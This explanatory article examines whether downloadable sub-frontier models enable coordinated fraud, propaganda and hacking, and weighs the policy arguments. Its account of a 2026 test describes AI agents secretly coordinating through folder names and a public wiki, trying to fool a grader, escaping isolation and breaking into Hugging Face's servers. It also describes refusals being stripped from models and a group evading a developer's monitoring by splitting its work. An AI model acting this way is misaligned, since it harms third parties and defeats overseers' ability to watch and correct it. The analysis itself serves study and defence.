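# Open-Weight Models Below the Frontier and Mass-Coordinated Harm

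## Open-weight models, the frontier, and the argument in question

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and change it. Many AI safety measures, from government testing to companies' own risk policies, focus on the few most capable models at any given time. Some researchers and security analysts argue that this leaves a gap, because less capable downloadable models, which such measures do not cover, can already run scams, propaganda and hacking campaigns that consist of a great many ordinary acts.

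### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is in practice a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Each one sets how strongly one part of a network acts on another. Training adjusts them all a little at a time until the network predicts text well, and then they stay fixed. Anyone who has the file of weights and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic has the model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to its model card, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at any one step.

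A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and users send it text and get text back through an app or a programming interface. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) lists what this allows the developer to do, which includes updating, restricting or withdrawing the model and seeing who is using it and for what. The developer loses these abilities over any copy of the model that others download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from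 Hugging Face, the main public repository for models.

A model needs more than open weights to count as open source. The standard definition of open source also requires an account of the training data, which the software foundation Mozilla found in none of the sixteen notable open releases it checked for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). People who download a model without this account can run and alter it, but they cannot rebuild it.

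Open-weight models have considerable benefits, as nearly everyone in this debate accepts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, describes them in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Users can host the model privately, without sending data back to its maker, and adapt it to a particular job. They pay only for computing, and nobody else can change or retire the model they are using. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. Mozilla points to a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and to East African farmers who use phones with no signal to diagnose diseased cassava leaves.

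### A frontier that moves

Frontier models are the most capable models in existence at a given date. Sub-frontier models are measurably less capable than the frontier models of the same date. The label therefore describes how a model compares with others of its time, not what it can do. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that is free to download. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was at the frontier when OpenAI released it in December 2025.

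*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. A model three months behind the frontier at that point is ahead of every model released in 2025. Older claims about what sub-frontier models cannot do are therefore useful only if they are dated.

The gap also depends on the task, and a model with a good general score can still be far behind in one skill. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its general index, above GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (both 53) and below only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model had ranked so high against the frontier before. Moonshot AI released the weights in early November, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases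 Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). But in July the British and American institutes had tested its immediate predecessor, Kimi K3, on hacking, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models.

### Server models and laptop models

The phrase "open-weight models below the frontier" covers two very different kinds of model. Kimi K3 is a near-frontier model that needs data-centre hardware to run. The chipmaker NVIDIA tested it on eight of its GB300 data-centre processors, with each weight compressed to about four bits. Even at that size, the weights alone take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. Tom's Hardware, in *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi K3*, described the potential users as anyone with "a contemporary rack of AI GPUs", which most people don't have.

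*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) sets the upper limit for a small model at 30 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits per weight, a model of that size needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming graphics card or a well-equipped laptop can provide. Puri, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, also measured how fast such models improve. He took the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, averaged each model's scores over six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following, and examined how large a model had to be to reach a given average. For an average of 35 per cent, the necessary size fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52 per cent. Puri warns that developers may have tuned their models to such tests, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a model is useful.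 The newest Llama models he plotted are from Meta's 3.3 release, so his curves show a trend but do not cover the small models of late 2026.

The two sorts of model are easy to conflate, as if one model had the ability of the large one and the privacy and low cost of the small one. Hadley does this when he calls a frontier model without its refusals, running on private hardware, "accessible, cheap, simple to use". Later in the same article he grants that a model of 2.8 trillion parameters is beyond an individual with hardware at home, but he argues that size is "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". Somebody with servers in a permissive country could run the large model and sell access to anyone with an account. A large model can also be distilled, or compressed into a smaller one that keeps much of its performance. Both routes are possible, but each adds a step, and a hosting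 service is a business that somebody can find and shut down, unlike a file on a laptop.

### Agents, harnesses and safeguards

A model by itself only turns text into more text. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps. It takes an action, such as running a program or searching the web, reads the result and picks the next action. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a harmless example in which the company had the model build a simulator of human walking. The model analysed its results, diagnosed faults and revised the controls over 167 separate missions, until the simulated figure, which had been collapsing within seconds, walked for 11.2 seconds.

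Software called a harness makes this possible. It passes the model's commands to the tools, stores notes between steps and can divide work among several agents. Puri counts such arrangements among the reasons small models now do work that once required large ones.

Safeguards are whatever stops a model from helping with harm. Developers train refusals into the model's weights. They also filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its use, and ban accounts. Filters, monitoring and bans depend on control over access, so a developer who publishes the weights can no longer count on them. The published weights include the trained refusals, but AISI describes these as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. A stripped model is an open-weight model that has lost its refusals; hobbyists call it "abliterated". Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models modified specifically to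 disable safeguards. Hadley acknowledges that removing refusals can make a model somewhat worse.

### The argument

The harms in question involve an operator, the person or group directing the models. They come from volume and coordination, and don't require exceptional ability. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. Some serious harms come from many coordinated acts, none of which needs frontier ability.
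2. Sub-frontier models can perform those acts well enough and cheaply enough.
3. Open weights give malicious people lasting, unsupervised use of such models, and this adds to what those people could do anyway.
4. Frontier-only measures, meaning rules and practices that apply only to the most capable models or their developers, do not reach these models.

**Conclusion:** frontier-only measures miss a substantial share of the harm.

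The argument works only if every step is true. If a hacking campaign consists of ten thousand routine acts and one that only a frontier model can do, keeping that model from the operator makes the whole campaign fail, however well a free model handles the routine acts. The third step makes two claims, and one can be true without the other, because a model may run entirely unmonitored and still give a spammer nothing that his old scripts did not. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond existing tools, and much of the disagreement is about how large that is.

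"Substantial share" is a claim about quantity. A person could accept all four premises and still think the missed harm is small compared with what a misused frontier model might do. Adding to frontier measures would satisfy the conclusion, which does not require dropping them or banning open-weight models.

### Who makes the case

Puri's paper of January 2026 is the fullest statement of the argument, though it covers only small models. He observes that governments have mostly used computing power to gauge danger. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, and American export controls restrict the most powerful chips, but small models escape both. He estimated the computing that several kinds of campaign would take, from disinformation to voice-cloning fraud, and concluded that consumer hardware would be enough for nearly all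 of them. He thinks lowering the thresholds would not help, because ordinary jobs such as transcribing calls or predicting the shape of proteins used more computing than any of the campaigns. He admits that it is "not totally proven" that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out the campaigns, so the paper rests partly on his expectation that they soon will be if they are not already.

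Tech Against Terrorism, the London non-profit that Hadley directs, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 by a different argument. Hadley focuses less on a model's size than on its willingness to help. A model's ability limits how much help it could give, he argues, and its safeguards determine how much it does give. In his organisation's tests, the two models stripped of safeguards gave nearly everything a would-be attacker asked for. He thinks that policy still assumes every model is closed. A government worried about a closed model can get the company to withdraw it, but it cannot withdraw a file that thousands of people already hold. Much of his concern is about lone attackers with a patient assistant, which is not mass-coordinated harm, so his case supports the premises about open weights and frontier-only measures better than the one about coordinated acts. He does not want open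 models banned. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) calls instead for intervention where models are distributed and evaluated.

The same argument has been made about hacking. A commentary on the security-policy site Lawfare argues that open-weight models have come close enough to the frontier to be "extremely useful in orchestrating various offensive cybersecurity tasks", even though the model it discusses was worse than its closed rivals at finding and exploiting new flaws. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI summarized the argument as "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", a line quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

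### Who doubts it

The most direct doubts concern marginal risk. In a 2026 article, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical. Hadley summarises the article and largely agrees with it. But when they observe that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, he replies that a stripped model is exactly such a tool.

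In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger level, and was barely more capable than existing open-weight models. They judged the net new harm from releasing it to be limited. They measured what one more release adds to a world that already has open-weight models, whereas Hadley measures a model against what a competent person could find by searching the web. A model that adds little by their standard could still add a good deal by Hadley's. Their results also cover biology and hacking rather than fraud and propaganda, where the argument about coordinated acts is strongest.

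Other positions accept a good part of the description and draw a different lesson from it:

- **Frontier measures buy time.** Because open-weight models trail closed ones by some months, defenders have what AISI calls a window in which to prepare before the same abilities circulate without the same safeguards.
- **The frontier deserves the attention.** Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, confined their assessment to risks arising there on the ground that uncertainty is high and careful analysis especially valuable, though they still cover scams and open-weight models.
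- **Limits on computing at least cap the scale of an attack.** Puri raises this objection against himself and answers that scale does not always translate into impact.
- **Companies will deal with the problem unprompted, because it costs them money.** Puri lists this one too, and replies that surveys show firms struggling for want of resources, expertise and incentives.
- **Openness is worth its risks.** Mozilla makes the positive case, and reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and declined it.
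- **Release should come in tiers.** *Beyond the Binary* (2026) rejects the choice between open and closed and would have developers open a model only on credible evidence that its risks can be kept in check.

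## What mass-coordinated harm is

Mass-coordinated harm is harm caused by many acts combined towards one goal, none of which needs exceptional ability. For example, fifty fake accounts might praise the same candidate and reply to one another as though they were fifty strangers. Writing any one of the posts takes no special skill, but a voter who sees the whole exchange may conclude that the candidate is widely liked, which a single post would not suggest.

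Harms of this kind meet two tests. A harm meets the separation test if it would be much smaller had the same acts taken place separately, without a shared plan or shared information. The number of acts must stay the same in the comparison, because ten thousand thefts do more damage than one even if the thieves act independently, so volume alone is not enough. In symbols, if n acts would do harms h₁, h₂, … hₙ separately and H together, then H must be much larger than h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ. Nobody can measure these amounts exactly, and "much larger" is a matter of judgement.

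A campaign passes the ordinary-ability test if someone or something of ordinary ability could do each act. It fails if even one indispensable step needs a rare expert or a frontier model. An ordinary person is a more stable standard than a sub-frontier model, whose abilities change every few months. But models still fail at some things that most people find easy, so a campaign can pass the test and be too hard for a weak model.

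Some work gains little from coordination. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared agents hunting for software flaws alone and as a team. ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production*, a summary of the study, describes 45 agents searching 15 open-source projects. The agents either worked alone, each on its own section of code, or shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. Working alone, agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The team did about as well with the same number of tokens, according to Anderson in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. If a flaw sits in one stretch of code, an agent that reads that stretch can find it without help. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in a real attack, where many agents can act before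 the defenders respond and can use one another's discoveries to decide what to look for.

### Four neighbouring cases

Designing a pathogen could cause enormous harm, but it is a single task that requires great expertise, and additional people are little use to a group without that expertise. Measures that cover only frontier models suit this danger fairly well because there is one scarce ability to withhold.

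When thousands of people separately make fake sexual images of classmates or colleagues, each act is easy, and the injury to one victim does not depend on what happens to the others, so the total harm is the sum of the individual injuries. That total may well be larger than the harm from most coordinated campaigns, and open-weight models may contribute to it. But because these people act separately, the police have no network to break up.

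A gang that uses a chatbot to draw up rotas and translate messages is harder to classify, since its crimes might pass both tests. But people still commit those crimes, so its members' time limits what the gang can do, although the model saves them some paperwork. The argument about sub-frontier models must therefore also require that the models carry out most of the acts themselves.

Agents can also coordinate without a malicious operator asking them to. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and the cheating suddenly spread through the group. Other agents tried to stop it but lacked the tools. Keeping models away from criminals would not have prevented this. The responsibility lies with whoever trains and runs the agents, as it did in a much more serious case that summer.

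### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a known flaw in a piece of software to fetch a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant them to work in isolation. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents went on to discuss with one another.

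All the agents could fetch software packages from the same internal store. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could create folders there, and that other agents could read the folders' names. It made a folder whose name was a request for help. Three hours later 53 agents were using folder names as a message board. By 13 July the board had about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators came from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, and OpenAI gave them the board's contents and the records of about 1,300 agents.

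The agents shared credentials, hacking tools, routes to the open internet and notes on how the test worked. Within an hour, one of them suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task. But agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to check how they had obtained the flag. Most of the later activity was an attempt to fool this grader. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

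The agents also divided the work. One with a large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and gave out hundreds of assignments. The recipients often passed parts of these on to others. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared equipment. They recruited agents that were near the end of their budgets for experiments likely to wreck those agents' own tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. For example, some agents set an alarm before submitting their answers. When the grading program ran, the alarm sent details of it to the board. The agent that had set the alarm was no longer running by then, so a lone agent could have learned nothing this way. The investigators caution that the group never found a general way to fool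 the grader, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for clues about the grader. On 10 July an agent found working credentials for the site exposed on the internet. The next day it discovered that a specially built dataset would make Hugging Face's servers disclose their files, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. About 700 took part in all. In its technical report, OpenAI says that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI worked out whose they were on 20 July.

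Over the following weeks, OpenAI disclosed that agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and that its engineers had wiped an earlier message board in July while repairing the package store. TechSpot reported that outside researchers had reconstructed about 18,000 posts from a German programming wiki, which OpenAI agents had used as a message board for around six weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki for weeks. The non-profit Transluce then linked the company's agents to further intrusions. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that one was at an Australian health statistics agency, where agents downloaded unpublished statistics but no patient data.

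*The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for the security group Cisco Talos, calls the activity "not a malicious intrusion", which puts it outside the argument about operators. It probably passes the separation test, because agents built on credentials and methods that other agents had found. It fails the ordinary-ability test, because the attack depended on previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. The main model was also unreleased and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was at the frontier. The incident shows that coordination can arise without anyone planning it, but it does not show what weaker models can do. OpenAI warns that open models "will soon reach comparable capabilities", but this is a forecast.

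Weaker models might not organise themselves like this. OpenAI believes its agents learned to collaborate through training in which models delegate work to one another. But a malicious operator can use a harness that supplies the plan, the roles and the message board from the start, so that the models only have to follow the plan.

### Fraud rings and separate plots

If one person runs a fraud ring with several hundred agents, and each agent finds its own victims and cons them from start to finish, the ring fails the separation test because the losses only add up. The ring passes if one agent makes the first approach, another poses as a bank official who confirms the story, and all of them draw on a shared record of who has paid before and which lies worked, because the acts then make one another more effective. Many rings would probably fall in between. Sharing also makes the ring easier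 to disrupt, since seizing the record or freezing a common bank account affects every agent at once.

A wave of unconnected extremist plots more clearly falls outside the definition. Twenty people who each plan an attack with a chatbot's help may frighten a country more than one would and overstretch its police, but nobody arranged for the plots to coincide. They would count as coordinated if a propagandist gave all twenty people the same date and assigned each a target. Without such a link, they are in the same category as the lone attackers Hadley worries about.

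### One conversation against ten thousand agents

A malicious person could have either a single conversation with a frontier model that does not refuse, or ten thousand weak agents that share a plan and can each keep up an ordinary exchange of messages. Comparing these hypothetical cases helps separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of their ability.

| Harm | One frontier conversation | Ten thousand weak agents |
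|---|---|---|
| Designing a new pathogen | Perhaps, if somebody can then make it | No |
| Advising a lone attacker | Yes | Yes, but one agent would do |
| Faking mass support for a cause | No | Yes |
| Defrauding thousands of people | No, though it could write the script | Yes |
| A break-in like the one at Hugging Face | No | No |

Using many weak agents does not help with the pathogen, because ten thousand bad designs don't add up to a good one and the operator cannot tell which design is good. Fraud and fake support are limited more by the number of conversations than by the quality of each message. The frontier model could write a better message than any of the weak agents, but it cannot hold ten thousand conversations at once.

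Neither the frontier model nor the weak agents could carry out the break-in alone, because it required finding new flaws and taking thousands of actions over several days. They might manage it together if the frontier model found the flaws and the weak agents did the rest. At Hugging Face, other agents reproduced the dataset trick soon after one agent discovered it, so the rare ability to find new flaws may be necessary at only a few points in a campaign. Real frontier models can also run as agents, and OpenAI's did.

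Premise 1, that some serious harms come from many coordinated acts that need no frontier ability, therefore looks sound for fraud and fake public support. Whether it holds for hacking depends on the target. A campaign against organisations that have left known flaws unrepaired could succeed without frontier ability, but an attack on a well-defended company may need it for at least one step.

### Was coordination already cheap?

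Troll farms, scam call centres and botnets all existed before language models. A troll farm pays people to post under false names, as Russia's Internet Research Agency did in its 2016 campaign, and a botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Troll farms and scam call centres are examples of serious harm from coordinated, ordinary acts, so they don't undermine premise 1. All three are a better objection to the claim that AI adds much, because they suggest that coordination was already cheap.

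The best reply is that the older methods forced a choice between adaptability and low cost. People in a call centre can hold a conversation and adapt, but they need wages, training and supervision, and any of them may quit or talk to a journalist. Hijacked computers are cheap but can only repeat simple instructions. Agents can converse, and adding another one takes computing time instead of a salary. The blogger baronca, who co-wrote an article on malicious AI swarms in the journal *Science*, argues in *AI* that AI "changes the cost of creating the crowd". Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) makes the similar point that, in hacking, such tools lower the cost of a "broad, patient, multi-stage campaign".

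Coordination among agents still has drawbacks. On the July message board, some agents overwrote others' work or ignored requests to pause, and one allowed about forty seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead. Fetterman quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that four agents that finish a job in half the time cost twice as much as one. Cheaper coordination matters only to people whom the cost was holding back, so a government that could already afford a troll farm gains less than a fraudster who could never have hired anybody. And baronca accepts that the OpenAI incident does not show that swarms have manipulated an electorate.

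### Does coordination give itself away?

Coordinated activity leaves patterns, such as accounts that post at the same times or break-ins that use the same server, and an investigator who finds one part can often trace the rest. Hugging Face caught the July intrusion when its software linked warning signs that might have meant little separately. AI agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Fetterman found that the OpenAI swarm's wider activity could be fully traced through public records.

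Patterns help only if someone can see them and acts on them. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the board again, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has since found that its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach if it had been running. But only whoever runs a model can monitor it this way, and the attacker may be the one running an open-weight model.

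The agents left public traces partly because they had to improvise with public websites. Fetterman notes that attackers' own swarms mostly use purpose-built infrastructure, which removes some of that evidence. An operator can also divide a job into pieces that each look innocent. According to Anderson, a hacking group got past Anthropic's monitoring in 2025 by splitting its work among several Claude agents.

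Detection helps more when the harm happens slowly. Fake supporters of a cause may need months to build an audience, and a platform that removes them halfway through prevents much of the damage. At Hugging Face, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers about two days after finding the first credentials. A fraud victim's money can be gone in an afternoon, long before anyone has enough cases to see a pattern.

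## When a weaker model is good enough

Ten thousand weak agents are useful to an operator only if each can do its own small job at least some of the time, at a price worth paying. Premise 2 is that sub-frontier models can do this. Whether they can depends on how long the job is, how often the operator can repeat it, and how serious a failure would be for him.

### The task threshold

Every task has a task threshold, a level of ability below which a model fails however often it tries. A model that has never seen Thai, for example, will not translate a Thai letter on its thousandth attempt. But if a model slightly above the threshold succeeds once in a hundred attempts, an operator who can pay for a thousand should get about ten successes.

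If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1 per cent, that is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and over 99 per cent after 500. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirmed this pattern on individual mathematics problems. The average over a whole set of problems improved much more slowly, because extra attempts soon solved the problems the model could nearly do and left those where its success rate was close to zero. An earlier study, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), found that curves of success against number of attempts have similar shapes within a model family but are shifted sideways. A weaker model can therefore roughly match a stronger one from the same family if it gets some multiple of the attempts.

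It is hard to prove that a success rate is zero. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, five failures in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45 per cent, and a hundred failures in a hundred attempts with a rate of nearly 3 per cent. AISI gives each model five attempts at each of its short hacking tasks. That is enough to compare averages over 70 tasks, but not to show that a model will never complete a particular one, and even rare successes may be enough if the model is very cheap to run.

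Spending more to let a model work for longer helps weaker models less. When AISI raised its token budgets, models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only at the higher budgets, and older models improved less than newer ones.

### Successes per dollar

An operator who has a budget B, pays c per attempt and succeeds at rate p can expect (B/c) × p successes, at a cost of c/p each. A model that fails far more often can therefore still cost less per success if its attempts are cheap enough.

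AISI's July 2026 price comparison shows how much costs can differ for one run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network, at the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | Cost per run | Runs for $8,500 | Success rate needed to match Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 | 100 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | 185 | just over half of Opus's |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 7,143 | about 1/71 of Opus's |

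If Opus succeeded in half its runs, $8,500 would buy 50 successes. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, would match that for the same money if it succeeded in 0.7 per cent of its runs. If its success rate were zero, a larger budget would not produce any successes.

AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. That is a 45-fold difference rather than 71-fold, probably because DeepSeek used more tokens on the same work.

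The same pattern appears outside hacking. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on workflows in which an agent sends a series of requests to simulated web services and repairs errors as it goes. On the longest workflows, of 20 parts, the closed model GPT-5.5 succeeded 72.7 per cent of the time at 17 cents a trial, and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded 69.1 per cent of the time at 0.8 cents. The difference in success rates may well be chance, since it rests on only eleven simulated worlds. At those rates, $100 buys about 430 successes from GPT-5.5 and about 8,600 from DeepSeek.

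Advertised prices leave out two of an operator's costs, one of which is the time spent sorting successes from failures. If an attempt costs c to run and v to check, and succeeds with probability p, each success costs (c + v)/p. To match Opus's cost per success, DeepSeek V4-Pro would need a seventy-first of Opus's success rate if checking were free, about a fifteenth if it cost $5, and a fifth if it cost $20. Some successes need no checking, such as a payment that arrives or a password that works. But a plausible, false report of a software flaw takes an expert's time, and an operator can be overwhelmed by such reports. Agents also have trouble checking their own work. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, AISI found that extra computing helps most where an agent can test its results, and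 very little where feedback is late or missing.

The other cost is hosting. The $1.19 figure is what a company charges to run the model on servers it can monitor. An operator who wants privacy must rent or buy hardware, and pays for it even when it is idle. The operator's cost per attempt might be higher or lower than the advertised one, depending on how heavily the hardware is used. AISI warns that real computing costs may vary because it did not get its open-weight models from their developers' own services.

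### Attempts that fail together

The formula gives the right average even if attempts fail in correlated ways, but correlation can make retrying the same target useless. If a model always succeeds against 1 per cent of targets and never against the rest, one attempt on each of a thousand targets would produce about ten successes, while a thousand attempts on one target would most likely produce none.

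Copies of one model tend to fail on the same things. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes pairs of agents running the same model, in which the first agent failed 39.4 per cent of its missions and the second 37.2 per cent. Both failed on 36.3 per cent of missions, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if their failures were unrelated. When the first agent failed, the second also failed about nine times in ten. One agent was apparently passing its work to the other, so some mistakes carried over, but the correlation also appeared when the two worked separately.

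Pairing agents from different vendors, as an operator might do to avoid this problem, weakened the correlation in that study without removing it. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that neither mixing models nor using fresh random seeds made a noticeable difference in groups of agents that worked together, and that agents overlooked similar security flaws in code. Anthropic saw a milder form of this similarity when 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code.

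Retrying worked much better in the tests by Wan and colleagues, who ran every task five times. The 19 models each completed between 85 and 92 per cent of tasks when one success in five runs was enough, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came top. When all five runs had to succeed, the gap between the best and worst models was 44 points. So on fairly routine work, the weaker models could do nearly everything the stronger ones could, but less reliably. This is the best case for an operator with a cheap model, provided that failed attempts do no damage.

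### Long chains of steps

Many jobs are chains of steps in which one mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability rⁿ. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps. The next table uses hypothetical reliabilities and the prices of Opus and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

| Model | Reliability per step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Expected successes per $85 |
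|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive, $85 a run | 95% | 19% | 0.19 |
| Cheap, $1.19 a run | 90% | 3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cheap, $1.19 a run | 80% | 0.08% | 0.06 |

The cheap model comes out well ahead at 90 per cent reliability per step, breaks even at about 83 per cent, and falls behind at 80 per cent. A low price makes up for less unreliability as the chain gets longer. To break even on a single step, the cheap model needs only a seventy-first of the expensive model's reliability, but it needs 88 per cent of that reliability per step over 32 steps and 96 per cent over 100.

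An operator could improve these odds by stopping each run at its first mistake. The cheap model's failed runs would then end after about five steps on average, and even at 80 per cent it would almost match the more expensive model. But mistakes often don't show until the end. In the 20-part workflows of *APIFlow-Bench*, excluding some that no model could finish, the model did all the work correctly in 77 per cent of failed runs and got only the final answer wrong.

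Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested whether real agents behave like the formula by running nine models on four artificial tasks of varying length. The formula's curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden trail, learning each stop only from the one before. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time over two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time over sixteen. These were older models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku, so the success rates are out of date, though the shape of the curve may still hold.

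Two other studies found results that differed from the formula's predictions, in opposite directions. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models, most of them open-weight, and found that success on long tasks fell faster than predicted. Qwen3 30B, a small model, succeeded 22 per cent of the time, where its record on short tasks implied 33. Wan and colleagues found that their 20-part workflows succeeded 74 per cent of the time, against a prediction of 41. They attribute this partly to their grading, which did not recheck every intermediate part, and partly to the tendency of models that handle the early parts of a workflow to handle the later ones too. Real campaigns probably vary in the same way, depending on how many of their steps are indispensable.

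*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. For an even chance of success, a model that is 80 per cent reliable per step can manage about three steps, one that is 90 per cent reliable between six and seven, and one that is 99 per cent reliable about 69. A new open-weight model that looks only slightly better on short tests may therefore be able to complete much longer tasks.

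### Splitting a job into small pieces

A harness can repeat each step until the answers agree, instead of repeating a whole chain. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the harness asked several fresh agents, giving them only the current position, the last move and the general strategy, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong. GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model even in 2025, finished without an error. The team estimated that the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b would have cost even less.

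If there is only one rival answer, an answer that leads by k votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − r)/r)ᵏ). The cheap model in the table above is 80 per cent reliable per step. Requiring a three-vote lead raises its reliability per step to 98.5 per cent and its chance of completing 32 steps from 0.08 to 61 per cent, for about five times the cost. On paper, $85 now buys about nine successes.

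But voting only helps if the model is right more than half the time on every step. If it is right 40 per cent of the time, the wrong answer wins more often and voting lowers reliability to 23 per cent. *LEAD* (2026) found that once a model is consistently wrong on one step, the whole task becomes practically impossible, even with majority voting and even if the model handles the other steps well. The task threshold then applies to the hardest step, not the average one. Voting also requires errors to be unrelated. In the Hanoi puzzle, two sets of answers to the same 10,000 questions had no errors in common, but that looks unusual compared with the evidence on copies that fail together.

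Somebody must also define the steps in advance, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves. A hacker exploring an unfamiliar network doesn't know the next 31 steps. Spam and fraud are more like the puzzle because they follow a script. But several different replies to a victim may all be good, so counting identical answers would not work.

### Better harnesses

A good harness can clearly help, but the evidence that it makes up for a model's weakness is mixed. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on programming tasks, using both a minimal harness and a more elaborate one, OpenCode. On repairing reported bugs, OpenCode did little for DeepSeek-R1, helped the middling DeepSeek models more, and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3 per cent with it and 33.7 per cent without. Only the newest models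 gained consistently when writing a whole program from scratch. The team infers that a model can be too weak to use a complicated harness.

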